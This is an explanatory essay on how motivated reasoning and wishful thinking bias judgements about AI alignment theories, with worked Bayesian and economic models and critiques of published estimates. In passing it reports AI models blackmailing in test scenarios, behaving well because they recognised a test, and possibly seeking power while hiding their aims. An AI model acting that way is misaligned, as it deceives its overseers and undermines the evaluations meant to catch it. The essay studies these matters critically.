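# Motivated reasoning and wishful thinking in judging AI alignment theories

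## What motivated reasoning is and why alignment theories invite it

Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased toward the conclusion a person wants to reach, usually without their noticing. Psychologists have studied it in disputes over gun control, climate change, veganism and the COVID-19 pandemic. It also matters in AI alignment, which is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Many of the people who judge whether alignment will succeed have jobs, money and reputations that depend on the answer.

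Suppose a researcher at an AI company has to judge a plan to build a model about as good as people are at alignment research, make sure it is trustworthy, and give it the harder job of aligning systems far more capable than any person. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, sets out a version of this plan in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). The researcher has several reasons to want the plan to work that have no bearing on whether it will. She can start on it now, by running experiments on existing models. It suits her employer, because it requires the company to keep building more capable models. She also thinks of herself as an engineer who fixes things, and the plan calls for people like that.

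Her counterpart at a non-profit, whose donors support him because he told them that alignment was nowhere near solved, would have about as much riding on the plan's failure as she has on its success. If the plan worked, his own research would lose its point, the donors might leave, and he would have to accept that he had been wrong for ten years.

People can engage in motivated reasoning without being dishonest. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) distinguish accuracy goals (wanting to be right) from directional goals (wanting a particular answer), and they think a person can hold both strongly at once. Caring about the truth therefore helps, but it does not rule out motivated reasoning. The possible motives they list include maintaining a positive self-image, gaining materially and saving effort. Whether self-image underlies all the others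 is an open question. For example, a coffee drinker who doubts a study on the harms of coffee may be protecting a pleasure or their image of themselves as a coffee drinker.

### The terms, and one update

In this report, an alignment theory is a claim about how hard alignment is, what training produces, or which plan would make advanced AI safe. Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, has drawn a scale of difficulty that runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. A claim that alignment belongs at a particular point on this scale is an alignment theory. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, uses the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) and thinks the evidence so far does not rule out Apollo-level difficulty. An optimist here thinks alignment is likely to succeed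 on the present course, and a pessimist thinks it is likely to fail.

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and a prior belief is the credence they hold before seeing some piece of evidence. Suppose the company researcher gives 40% to the theory that methods which work on today's models will go on working on far more capable ones. Then an audit comes in: the newest model misbehaves much less than the one before. She thinks this result 90% likely if the theory is true. If the theory is false she still thinks it 60% likely, since methods that break only on much more capable systems would look fine until then. The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Bayes' rule multiplies her prior odds by that ratio:

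(0.4 / 0.6) × 1.5 = 1

Odds of 1 are a credence of 50%, so the audit has moved her up by ten points.

The 60% is the weak spot because nobody has measured it or can look it up. If she had put it at 30%, the ratio would have been 3 and her credence would have risen to 67%. Her counterpart, starting from the same 40%, might put it at 85% and end at 41%. Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive bias before he moved to alignment, gives a real case in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*. Anthropic published a constitution, a set of written principles for the conduct of its model Claude. Using that news to update the claim that AI will go well requires dividing the probability of such a document in good futures by its probability in bad ones, and Herd calls any such figure "a pretty wild guess". If someone's wishes shift a guess like this, checking the arithmetic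 won't reveal it.

### Wanting it, believing it, and being known for it

Wishful thinking is the kind of motivated reasoning in which people believe a claim more strongly because they want it to be true. Psychologists use the term desirability bias for the measured effect of wanting an outcome on the probability people give it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. The two biases usually push in the same direction because people mostly hold beliefs that suit them.

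The case of a man at a non-profit shows how confirmation bias, wishful thinking and motivated reasoning differ. He has believed for a decade that alignment will fail, but he has two small daughters and badly wants to be wrong. When he reads an audit with good results, he may look for flaws simply because it conflicts with what he believes. This is confirmation bias, which doesn't require him to want any particular conclusion. He may instead be so relieved that he accepts the audit despite obvious flaws, which is wishful thinking working against his confirmation bias. Or he may look for flaws because he would lose his standing as the person who predicted the catastrophe if he accepted the audit. This is motivated reasoning without wishful thinking, because he wants to keep his standing but doesn't want the catastrophe to happen.

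Wanting a theory to be true is different from wanting to be a person who holds it, and the second desire can lead someone to a grim theory as easily as to a cheerful one. Psychologists call reasoning identity-protective when its motive is to defend one's place in a group or one's self-image. Herd thinks motives could push people's views on alignment in several directions: a wish for a bright future, attachment to a theory or a group, or a self-image as farsighted and able to face doom. Optimists can have a flattering self-image too, such as being the practical person who keeps building while others panic.

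People reasonably give extra weight to statements against interest, which are claims that leave the speaker with less money, status or comfort. Pessimism about AI is uncomfortable to believe, but it may well raise the speaker's status, depending on their peers, so the discomfort alone doesn't show that it is against their interest. Optimism from a safety researcher can also be a statement against interest if the researcher's friends all expect the worst.

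Herd writes that what looks like motivated reasoning can also come from differing priors, distrust of opposing sources or a general pull towards a coherent picture, and he gave these causes more weight as he read more of the research. Someone who sees only that a person is searching for flaws cannot tell which of these is at work, or whether anything is wrong at all, since a person with good grounds for a low prior should examine a surprising result closely.

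### Where feedback arrives and where it does not

Herd also holds that bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence, as in alignment theory. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, is the best-known account of when expert judgement deserves trust, and it gives this view some support. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting bad intuitions, while Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose quick judgements work. They expected to disagree, but both concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, prolonged practice in it, and rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could spot infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Stock-pickers and long-range political forecasters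 do not work under the same conditions and do not acquire the skill. *Expertise in Decision Making*, a handbook chapter by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus among researchers that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Confidence does not make up for the lack of those conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he felt just as certain as before.

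The paper is about skill and hardly discusses what people want to be true. Applying it to wishful thinking is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because the feedback that would train a person's hunches would also expose their wishful thinking. Where that feedback is missing, bad hunches and wishful beliefs can both last for years. Alignment also lacks the feedback needed to check calibration, the match between a person's stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. We can score a weather forecaster on a thousand days of rain forecasts, but whether humanity survives its first superhuman AI is a single event that has not happened yet.

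Herd argues that alignment researchers can write out long, explicit arguments and still rely on hunches for how much weight each step gets. He compares two careful thinkers. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to end in disaster, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares listed conditions that must all hold for things to go well, thought each unlikely, and put the probability of disaster above 90%. When Herd accepted either framing, his own estimate moved sharply towards its author's. Forecasters with good track records built their skill on questions that resolved, and Herd doubts that it carries over to questions with no past cases to practise on.

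Much alignment work does get feedback, though. Leike describes automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to get another to misbehave and a third grades the transcript. By this measure, which he calls very imperfect, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025. Simple additions to the training data reduced one family of failures, including blackmail in test scenarios, to roughly zero. Earlier that year, he had written an internal memo because he was nervous about the effects of heavier reinforcement learning (training by reward). Evidence contradicted that worry within months, and he says the memo did not age well.

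Hubinger's estimates offer something close to a controlled comparison, because one person, reasoning in the same way, put probabilities on several risks at the start of 2024 and revisited them nearly two years later. He had given a 5–10% chance that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment. Models then grew a great deal without the problem appearing, and he cut the estimate to 1–5%. He had given a 20–25% chance that long training on tasks such as running a business would select for systems that gather power and hide their aims. He still ranked this risk as the most concerning and left his estimate roughly unchanged, because developers had done so little training of this kind that almost nothing had tested the prediction.

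The most serious gap in evidence concerns AI systems that are more capable than their overseers. Hubinger says that when people can read a transcript and see that something is wrong, they can fix it and try again, but they lose that ground truth when the system is smarter than they are. Leike agrees about the gap but is much more hopeful about the outcome. He describes present work as alignment "on easy mode" and the later stage as improving a score on a test that researchers can neither look at nor fully trust.

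Kahneman and Klein call this hazard fractionated expertise. A financial analyst may be very good at judging a firm's commercial prospects but no good at judging whether its shares are cheap, and neither the analyst nor the client can easily see where the skill ends. A researcher skilled at correcting the behaviour of current models may feel just as sure about superhuman ones. Pessimists have had no practice with superhuman models either, so they have no better claim to expertise about them.

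Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. The closest parallel in alignment is a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test. Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed a dataset that caused much of this awareness in one model, and that the model was then both less aware of tests and less misaligned. His best guess was that awareness explained only a small part of the improvement, and he said he could not speak for other companies' models.

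Some optimists reply that the gap will close by itself. *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He expects progress to stay smooth and no single new model to gain a decisive advantage, so that people can fail at alignment many times, learn, and still be fine. If he is right, evidence about more capable systems will arrive gradually and in time to be useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist, fears there will be no time to iterate. A good part of the disagreement is about whether feedback will come in time, and there is no feedback yet on that question either.

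### Working on a theory and believing it

Tractability is how much progress people can make on a problem with the work they are able to do. It is a good reason to work on a theory but is not by itself evidence that the theory is true. Suppose the company researcher assigns a 30% probability to the theory that alignment is easy enough for experiments like hers to matter, and 70% to the theory that it is harder. If the easy theory is true, her career running experiments does ten units of good; otherwise it does none. If she worked on the harder version of the problem instead, where she can make little progress, she would do one unit of good if the hard theory is true and none if it is not. The expected value of the experiments is 0.3 × 10 = 3, and that of the alternative is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. She should run the experiments and still think the theory behind them is probably false, because the calculation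 takes the 30% as given and provides no reason to change it.

That is an uncomfortable way to spend a career, and the two judgements are easy to confuse in speech. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leike said that his field had a real angle of attack that it could iterate on, and immediately added that it was "pretty likely going to work". He had separate grounds for the second claim, among them that checking alignment research is easier than producing it, so the remark does not show motivated reasoning on his part. But a listener could easily take the first statement as support for the second.

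In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth accuses most of his colleagues of "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. He argues that this happens in two ways. The first requires no bias in anyone. Researchers who take on hard problems make no headway and leave for other work, such as governance, while those who take on easy problems have results to show and keep their funding, so over time the field fills with people working on easy problems. In the second, a researcher glimpses the hard core of a problem, sees nowhere to start, flinches away to something easier, and finds reasons afterwards. A reviewer of the essay answered that much of this streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. That is a fair point about how to spend researchers' time, and Wentworth himself allows that the easy problems might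 be the right ones. But it doesn't address his charge that people come to believe the easy problems are the ones that matter because they are the ones they can do.

Philosophers of science make a similar distinction. Dung's *Values in science and AI alignment research*, a manuscript not yet peer-reviewed, separates steering science, which includes choosing what to study, from justifying hypotheses. Everyone accepts that ethical and practical values belong in steering. Whether they belong in justification is disputed, but there is a serious argument that they do. Heather Douglas has argued that researchers who might err in either direction should ask which error does more harm before deciding how much evidence to demand. By that argument, a company should want very strong evidence before it treats a powerful model as safe. The potential harm affects how much evidence the company needs before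 acting on the claim, but not how probable it is that the model is safe.

Success on a tractable problem can be evidence for a theory if it would have been less likely under the rival theory. The likelihood ratio measures this difference, which was worth ten points in the audit above. Whether there is something to work on carries no weight by itself. When Alice finds no way to approach her problem, she learns something about the problem and about herself. But if she concludes that nobody will ever solve it, she has based her belief on what she can work on, just as Bob has.

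## Models of how a wanted conclusion gains credence

Nobody can come to believe that alignment is easy simply by deciding to. Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, says in *Valence & Beliefs* (2023) that the brain has effective ways of limiting wishful thinking, though they don't eliminate it. He notes that we don't spend the day reopening an empty wallet in the hope of finding it full. A model of wishful thinking therefore has to explain how wanting a conclusion can make it more credible despite these limits. Economists and neuroscientists have proposed several such models, which differ on when the bias should be large and whom it should affect.

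### Comfort against accuracy

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) starts from the fact that people enjoy looking forward to good things. Someone who expects to be rich next year is happier this year, whether or not the money arrives. But she also acts on the belief, so she saves too little. In the paper's economic model, a person holds the beliefs that maximize her average happiness over her life, counting both the pleasure of expecting good things and the results of acting on the expectation. The process is subconscious, and she doesn't know that her beliefs are biased.

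A toy version shows how the trade-off works. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of p = 0.3 in the theory behind the company researcher's experiments. If she holds it with credence q, she gets comfort of s × q, where s is how much she wants the theory to be true. Her error costs her k × (q − p)², where k is how expensive mistakes are. Comfort minus cost is highest at

q = p + s/2k

With s = 0.2 and k = 0.5, her credence is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, although the evidence supports a credence of only 0.3.

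The bias appears because small errors do very little harm. Moving from 30% to 31% gives the researcher 0.002 of comfort and does 0.00005 of harm, a fortieth as much. Each further point does more harm than the last, and at 50% the harm from the next point would slightly exceed the comfort it adds. Brunnermeier and Parker find the same pattern in their full model, where a little optimism usually brings a first-order gain and only a second-order loss. The researcher would go to 70% if errors were half as harmful (k = 0.25) and stop at 40% if they were twice as harmful.

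For an individual alignment researcher, k is small, even though a mistake in alignment could kill everyone. It measures how much worse things go for her because she believes 50% instead of 30%, and one researcher's credence hardly changes whether humanity survives. Any harm may also be many years away. On this model she should be nearly accurate about whether Thursday's training run will crash, where being wrong would set her back a day, and least accurate about whether alignment will succeed. An executive who decides what the company builds has a larger k, because her errors change what happens, though she may well have a larger s too.

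The formula also works for pessimists. If the researcher's counterpart at the non-profit wants the theory to be false as much as she wants it to be true, his s is −0.2 and he ends at 10%. Brunnermeier and Parker give an example in which people who start out identical come to hold opposite beliefs. Everyone can bet on or against a risky asset that has a 75% chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78% of people think the chance is 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% think it is 38% and bet against it. Both groups are equally happy. The second group is pessimistic about the asset but optimistic about its own bet. Likewise, the man at the non-profit can be biased towards pessimism without enjoying it, because he has staked his career on it.

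The weak point of this model is p, the true odds. If the bias shrinks when errors have serious consequences, some process in the brain has to respond to the true odds, even though the person can't recover them from her own beliefs. Brunnermeier and Parker describe that process only loosely and admit that it is speculative. In alignment nobody knows the true odds, so it is hard to see what such a process would respond to. The model gives good reasons to expect a bias, and a larger one when errors have only minor consequences, but its exact figures shouldn't be applied to alignment.

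### Thoughts that people drop

Byrnes's own explanation doesn't require anyone to know p. He describes the brain as having a predictive model of the world, which the senses correct, and a separate reward-driven system that decides what to do and what to attend to. Wants can't change the predictive model directly, which is why someone who wants money still sees that the wallet is empty. But they affect what a person reads, whom she talks to and which thoughts she pursues, and the model learns from all of these. Someone who reads fifty news stories about violent members of a political movement will sincerely come to believe that its members are violent.

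Valence is Byrnes's term for the brain's running signal of how good or bad a thought seems. People tend to stay with thoughts of positive valence and drop thoughts of negative valence. Suppose the company researcher tries to list the ways her plan could fail. She has to keep the failure in mind while she looks for events that could lead to it. Failure would mean embarrassment and a lot of extra work, so the search is unpleasant and she gives up at the first excuse. Looking for ways the plan could succeed is enjoyable, so she can keep doing it for hours. She ends up with a long list of ways it could succeed and a short list of ways it could fail, and every item on both may be true. Byrnes thinks this is why organisations often give the job of attacking a plan to a separate team, whose members want to find flaws.

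In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd describes the same process, drawing on research he co-wrote about dopamine and decision-making. He thinks people turn away from an uncomfortable argument before consciously facing it, because they have learnt that such arguments can end in admitting a mistake and revising everything connected to it. He caught himself doing something similar with the article, which he had put off writing because he was afraid of doing it badly and turning readers against the subject.

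Herd also suspects that people tend to stop thinking when they reach a conclusion they like. This can bias a person even if every step of her reasoning is correct, because she stops before finding an objection that she would have found with another hour of thought. Checking her argument line by line won't reveal this bias. Later she remembers the conclusion much better than the steps.

If this account is right, optimists about alignment should have detailed stories of success and thin ones of failure, and pessimists the reverse. A pessimist whose standing depends on being right about disaster would find "and then the plan fails" a rewarding ending. Byrnes accepts that people sometimes want to fail, as when a small child who has been told to do something without help makes a show of being unable to.

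Fear is an exception because it can make people dwell on outcomes they don't want. A parent whose child has missed a curfew may imagine an injury, an arrest or a murder without wanting any of them. Byrnes thinks anxiety holds the parent's attention involuntarily, much as an itch does. In the same way, a frightened researcher could produce dozens of disaster scenarios and come to think disaster more likely. This could bias their credence, but it isn't motivated reasoning, because no part of them wants the disaster.

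Valence can also affect what people mean by a word. Byrnes gives the example of someone who likes religion, dislikes Scientology and says that Scientology isn't really a religion. Similarly, a person who likes an AI company may count training its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests as progress on alignment, while a person who dislikes the company may call it product development. They would then assign different probabilities to "alignment is going well" without disagreeing about any fact.

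The attention account's fit with everyday experience is weak evidence for it, and one reader of Byrnes's post doubted that a bias towards positive thoughts was fundamental. A rival explanation treats motivated reasoning as one case of something broader. Simon and Read, in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, argue that people adjust their beliefs, feelings and goals together until they form a coherent whole. This usually helps them, but it misleads them when one element is wrong or has too much weight. On their view, an engineer who trusts her colleagues and enjoys her work might find that "the plan will succeed" fits with everything else she thinks, and her wish for it to succeed would be one influence among several.

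### When denial spreads

So far each person has been biased alone. The economist Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asks when one person's refusal to face bad news gives others a reason to refuse as well. In his model, the members of a group work on a joint project, and each chooses whether to put in effort (e = 1, at a cost c) or not (e = 0). Each member eventually receives

θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

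Here θ is how good the project is, and 1 − α is how much each member's payoff depends on the others. Before choosing, everyone sees the same news. With probability g the news is good and the project is worth θH > 0. Otherwise the news is bad and the project is worth only θL. Members also enjoy or dread their future payoff in advance, and s is the weight on these feelings. After bad news, a member can accept it and stop working, or explain it away and carry on.

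The result depends on the sign of θL. If it is negative, so that carrying on after bad news does harm, each member's denial makes the others more inclined to deny. Groups with the same evidence can then settle into either shared realism or shared denial, for some values of s, when

(1 − g)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The left side reflects the appeal of believing that the project is good, which exists regardless of what the others do. The right side is the harm a member suffers from the others' mistakes, which she can avoid thinking about if she also denies the bad news.

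Suppose five teams share a project that is worth +5 if the news is good and −5 if it is bad. Good news has a probability of 0.8, effort costs 0.5, s is 0.25, and α is 0.2, which makes every team's effort count equally. The example leaves out discounting and any mental strain from denial. The left side of the condition is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the right side is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the condition holds.

If the other four teams accept the bad news and stop, a fifth team that also accepts it gets 0. If the fifth team denies the news, it loses 0.5 to effort and 1 to real damage from its own work, and gains 1.25 from false hope. Its total is then −0.25, so it does better to accept the news.

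If the other four teams are in denial, the fifth team loses 4 from their work whatever it does. If it faces the facts, it loses another 1 from dreading that loss, for a total of −5. If it joins the denial, its real loss rises to 5 and it loses 0.5 to effort, but it gains 0.75 from hope, for a total of −4.75. (The hope is smaller than before because the team's members know they tend to explain bad news away, so they put the chance of a good project at 80% instead of 100%.) Denial is now slightly better, though the news and the team's character are the same as before and only the other teams' attitude has changed. All five teams end up at −4.75 when they could have had 0.

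No team learns anything from the others in this example. Bénabou gave everyone the same news so that his result couldn't come from ordinary herding, in which people copy others who may know more.

If θL is positive, carrying on still helps the group after bad news, and each member benefits somewhat from the others' excessive optimism. That makes the news less frightening and easier to accept, so denial by some members makes the others less likely to deny it. Bénabou calls this useful optimism group morale. Both cases probably occur in alignment. A team that studies the internal workings of models may produce something useful even if its favourite theory is wrong, so its optimism should do little harm and shouldn't reinforce itself. A theory that a company uses to justify building much more capable systems is more dangerous, because everyone suffers if people keep acting on it after the evidence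 goes against it.

AI companies are a fairly good fit for Bénabou's description of the enterprises most at risk of denial, though he doesn't discuss AI. Such enterprises work with new, complex technology that usually pays off and occasionally leads to disaster, and their members can't easily leave. AI researchers can change jobs, which should weaken the effect where money and reputation are at stake. But resigning wouldn't protect them from a global catastrophe, and Bénabou thinks problems that no individual can do much about, such as global warming, also encourage denial.

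In Bénabou's model, worse news can shock a group out of denial, but it can also push a realistic group into denial if the members' fates are closely tied. A frightening test result might therefore make a close-knit company less willing to discuss the risk. The simple trade-off between comfort and accuracy does not predict this, because it implies that people are always less biased the more harm an error would do.

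He also shows that attitudes can spread down a hierarchy. Leaders who lose touch with reality hurt their employees much more than any one employee's errors hurt the leaders, so employees tend to adopt their leaders' realism or denial. If so, a thousand optimistic employees at one company may be much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions.

The mechanism can also favour pessimism. Bénabou writes in the abstract of an earlier working paper that the model accounts for fatalism and collective resignation. If most people in a research community have given up on alignment, news that the problem could be solved with enough effort would be painful, because the others won't make the effort. A member might then prefer to believe that nothing would have worked. A person who hates disappointment could also have a reason to dismiss good news, though Bénabou considers this defensive pessimism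 less realistic than hopeful denial.

When he wrote the paper, he knew of no formal study of motivated belief at the level of a whole firm or market, and he relied on case studies such as the inquiries into NASA's shuttle accidents. One of his better pieces of evidence is that, during the American housing bubble, managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. This suggests that the managers believed in the boom and weren't cynically selling it to others, but it doesn't show that they believed in it because their colleagues did.

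### Two lists for one question

A want may influence how someone divides up a question, before they look at any evidence. Herd illustrates this with two estimates of the risk from AI, Carlsmith's of near 5% and Soares's of above 90%. Carlsmith lists the steps by which things go wrong: someone develops advanced AI, it gains dangerous levels of power, its goals are misaligned, nobody corrects this, it seeks power, and the result is an existential catastrophe. Soares lists what has to go right: the state of the world must allow people to use AI for good, researchers must solve the technical problem well enough, and the organisations that have the AI must be run so that they use it well.

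Both lists are reasonable, but multiplying probabilities along a list lowers the probability of the final outcome, which is disaster on Carlsmith's list and success on Soares's. Someone who has no idea about any of the items and gives each a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two lists. On Carlsmith's list, the probability of disaster is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. On Soares's list, the probability of success is 0.5³, or 12.5%, which leaves 87.5% for disaster.

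She can catch the problem by working backwards. If disaster has a probability of 5%, and anything short of disaster counts as success, then Soares's three conditions must each have a probability of about 98%. If disaster has a probability of 90%, then Carlsmith's six steps must also each have a probability of about 98%. Anyone who accepts one author's conclusion must therefore be almost certain of every item on the other's list, and may well find that they aren't.

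Some of the gap comes from different assumptions and disagreements about the facts rather than from framing. Carlsmith allows that nobody may build advanced AI, while Soares assumes that people will build it soon. Herd doesn't suggest that either man chose his list to reach a conclusion he wanted, and he thinks that experts who have read the counterarguments can switch between framings. But a person who wanted a low number could get one by choosing Carlsmith's list and filling it in honestly, and a person who wanted a high number could do the same with Soares's.

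### Small biases multiplied

Herd is mainly concerned that biases at different stages of thinking build on each other. Someone chooses a framing, selects evidence within it, evaluates what they selected and later remembers some of it better than the rest. He represents the bias at each stage as a Bayes factor, as if the person had received a piece of evidence that didn't exist. He repeats all four stages for social influence, since the people we trust have biases of their own, and multiplies the eight factors together. His four types of reasoner all start from evidence that warrants a credence of 50%. In the table, the social column combines his four social factors into one, and the last column is a recalculation explained below.

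| Type of reasoner | Framing | Selection | Evaluation | Memory | Social influence, all four stages | Total Bayes factor | Credence after Herd's adjustment | Credence with 0.7 applied to log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful debiaser | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 58% | 58% |
| Careful selector of evidence | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 1.69 | 2.86 | 69% | 68% |
| Typical thinker | 1.25 | 1.9 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 3.08 | 9.01 | 86% | 82% |
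| Motivated, in an echo chamber | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 10.08 | 63.5 | 97% | 95% |

For the typical thinker, who represents the average participant in a psychology study, the four individual factors multiply to 1.25 × 1.9 × 1.12 × 1.1 = 2.93. The social factors are the same except that selection rises from 1.9 to 2, which gives 3.08. Multiplying the two results gives odds of 9.01, or a credence of 90%. But Herd thinks the biases don't all push in the same direction, so he applies a "correlation" of 0.7, which lowers the odds to 6.6. That is a credence of just under 87%, which he rounds down to 86%.

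The bias can go either way. If two typical thinkers saw the same balanced evidence about alignment, but one was inclined towards hope and the other towards doom, they would end up about 87% and 13% confident in the hopeful conclusion, respectively.

Herd calls the figures very rough and invites readers to substitute their own. He calls the 1.25 for framing a "pure wild guess", because he found no experiment close enough to use. It would move a credence of 50% only to 56%. That seems small compared with the gap between Carlsmith's list and Soares's, though it may be about right for someone who regularly tries both. For the social factors, he mostly assumed that other people's biases are as large as one's own. He based the figures for selecting, evaluating and remembering evidence on laboratory studies, mostly of ordinary people answering simpler questions.

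The figure for selecting evidence has the most effect on the results and is one of the hardest to justify. It comes from a meta-analysis in which people were nearly twice as likely to choose material that agreed with them as material that didn't. That is a ratio of reading choices, but Herd uses it as a likelihood ratio. Suppose someone reads four articles in favour of a theory and two against, all independent and equally strong. The two unfavourable articles cancel two of the favourable ones. The remaining two multiply the odds by only 1.21 if each favourable article multiplies them by 1.1, but by 9 if each multiplies them by 3. A reader who remembers that she chose the articles herself can also correct for the imbalance.

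This matters because the typical thinker and the careful selector differ only in how they select evidence, alone and through other people, so the whole difference between 86% and 69% depends on that conversion. The careful selector may also describe alignment researchers better, since Herd notes that experts usually know the main arguments on both sides. He suggests that selection among experts is more about which arguments they take seriously, which nobody has measured.

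The figure for evaluating evidence has a similar problem. People rate congenial evidence roughly 12% more highly, and Herd turns this into a factor of 1.12, but a quality rating isn't a likelihood ratio. He also applies the factor only once. If it applied separately to each of ten pieces of evidence, the combined factor would be about 3.1, so correcting the table wouldn't necessarily make the estimated biases smaller.

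The 0.7 adjustment has no clear basis. Herd says he multiplies the total Bayes factor by 0.7, but his figures match a formula that multiplies only the part above 1: 1 + 0.7 × (9.01 − 1) = 6.6. The choice hardly matters for the typical thinker, but plain multiplication would give the very careful debiaser 52% instead of 58%, and it would turn any total below about 1.43 into a bias in the opposite direction. If the 0.7 is meant to put the biases at 70% of their full combined strength, it makes more sense to apply it to the logarithm of the odds, because Bayes factors add up on that scale. The typical thinker then ends at 82%.

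More fundamentally, the eight biases may not be separate. If Simon and Read are right that one pull towards coherence affects framing, selection, evaluation and memory, the experiments at each stage may partly measure the same thing, and multiplying their results would count it several times. The social factors may overlap too, since people often trust colleagues because they already agree with them. Contact with reality can also correct a person between stages, which the table doesn't allow for. However, the product could be too low, because Herd leaves out an effect he thinks may be very large for non-experts. If B's opinion already reflects A's, anyone who updates on both counts A's opinion twice, and this can happen many times in a community where everyone reads everyone else.

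Herd stands by the claim that biases compound, which doesn't depend on his particular numbers. Four separate biases of only 10% each, all in the same direction, would raise a warranted credence of 50% to 59%. He offers one rough check on the larger totals, a poll in which Republicans and Democrats differed by 57 percentage points on whether the 2020 election was stolen. But the two groups also relied on different news sources and began with different beliefs, so we can't tell from the poll how much of the gap came from bias. No study has followed a belief through all the stages and measured how far it moved.

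## Laboratory experiments and how they separate motive from prior belief

Even one stage of this process is hard to measure, because someone who believes a theory on good grounds and someone who believes it because she wants to may respond to new evidence in exactly the same way. The political scientist Andrew Little proved this for one natural kind of model in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (2021). The people in his model want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion. Each of them has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person who wants only to be accurate but starts from a different prior belief. Whatever evidence the two see, they end up with the same beliefs. Little extended the argument in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating* (2025).

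### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben work at the same AI company. The evidence Ana has seen supports a credence of 20%, or odds of 0.25, in the theory that today's alignment methods will keep working on much more capable systems. But she has built her career on the theory, and her wish for it to be true multiplies her odds by 4, so she gives it 50%. Ben has no preference about whether the theory is true. He also gives it 50%, but he has seen some experiments that Ana hasn't, and his evidence supports that credence.

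Both then read an encouraging audit with a likelihood ratio of 1.5:

Ana: 0.25 × 1.5 × 4 = 1.5

Ben: 1 × 1.5 = 1.5

Ana and Ben both now have odds of 1.5 on the theory, a credence of 60%. If they then read a worrying audit that is three times as likely if the theory is false, both drop to odds of 0.5, or 33%. Their credences will stay equal after any later audit, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. Ana could have applied her factor of 4 before she read anything, which would have given her the same prior as Ben.

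An observer who knows about Ana's career may still feel sure that she is biased. But his evidence is her career, not her beliefs, so he would have to accuse Ben too if Ben had the same career. Dan Kahan, who studies politically motivated reasoning, describes this problem in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*. He warns that unless researchers can point to a mechanism, they end up explaining a belief by its usefulness and then citing its usefulness as the evidence. Little concludes that comparing how people with different parties or priors respond to information cannot help detect motivated reasoning. The same would apply to comparing employees of AI companies with their critics.

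The example is also easier for the observer than real life, because he knows that the audit has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (2025), Little and Salvatore Nunnari point out that knowing a person's credence before and after a piece of news isn't enough to judge the update. The observer must also know how strong the news was as evidence, and for most alignment evidence he can only guess.

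It matters a lot whether a wish affects the prior or the likelihood ratio. Ana's factor of 4 applies only once. If she read ten encouraging audits and no worrying ones, she would reach 98%, compared with 94% without the wish, and the gap would shrink from 30 points to about 5. Little and Nunnari consider this kind of bias less serious in the long run, since people with different motives eventually converge. But Kahan's definition, as the Cultural Cognition Project presents it, is about people whose politics determine the likelihood ratio. If Ana's wish made every encouraging audit seem 20% stronger than it was, ten of them would multiply her odds by an unwarranted 1.2¹⁰ = 6.2, and the error would grow with each further one. In alignment, where direct evidence is scarce, even a one-off bias could last a whole career.

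### What an unbiased reader does with bad news

Many older experiments found that people think better of arguments that support their existing views. Little and Nunnari cite Taber and Lodge (2006) as a leading example. But an unbiased person would often favor such arguments too.

Suppose half of the studies on some question are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are worthless and give either answer with equal probability. A reader who is 80% confident in a theory expects a sound study to support it with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a worthless one with probability 0.5. If a study supports the theory, she should think it is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5) = 60% likely to be sound. If an otherwise identical study contradicts the theory, she should think it is only 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5) = 34% likely to be sound. She could rate the two studies this differently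 even if she didn't care which answer was right.

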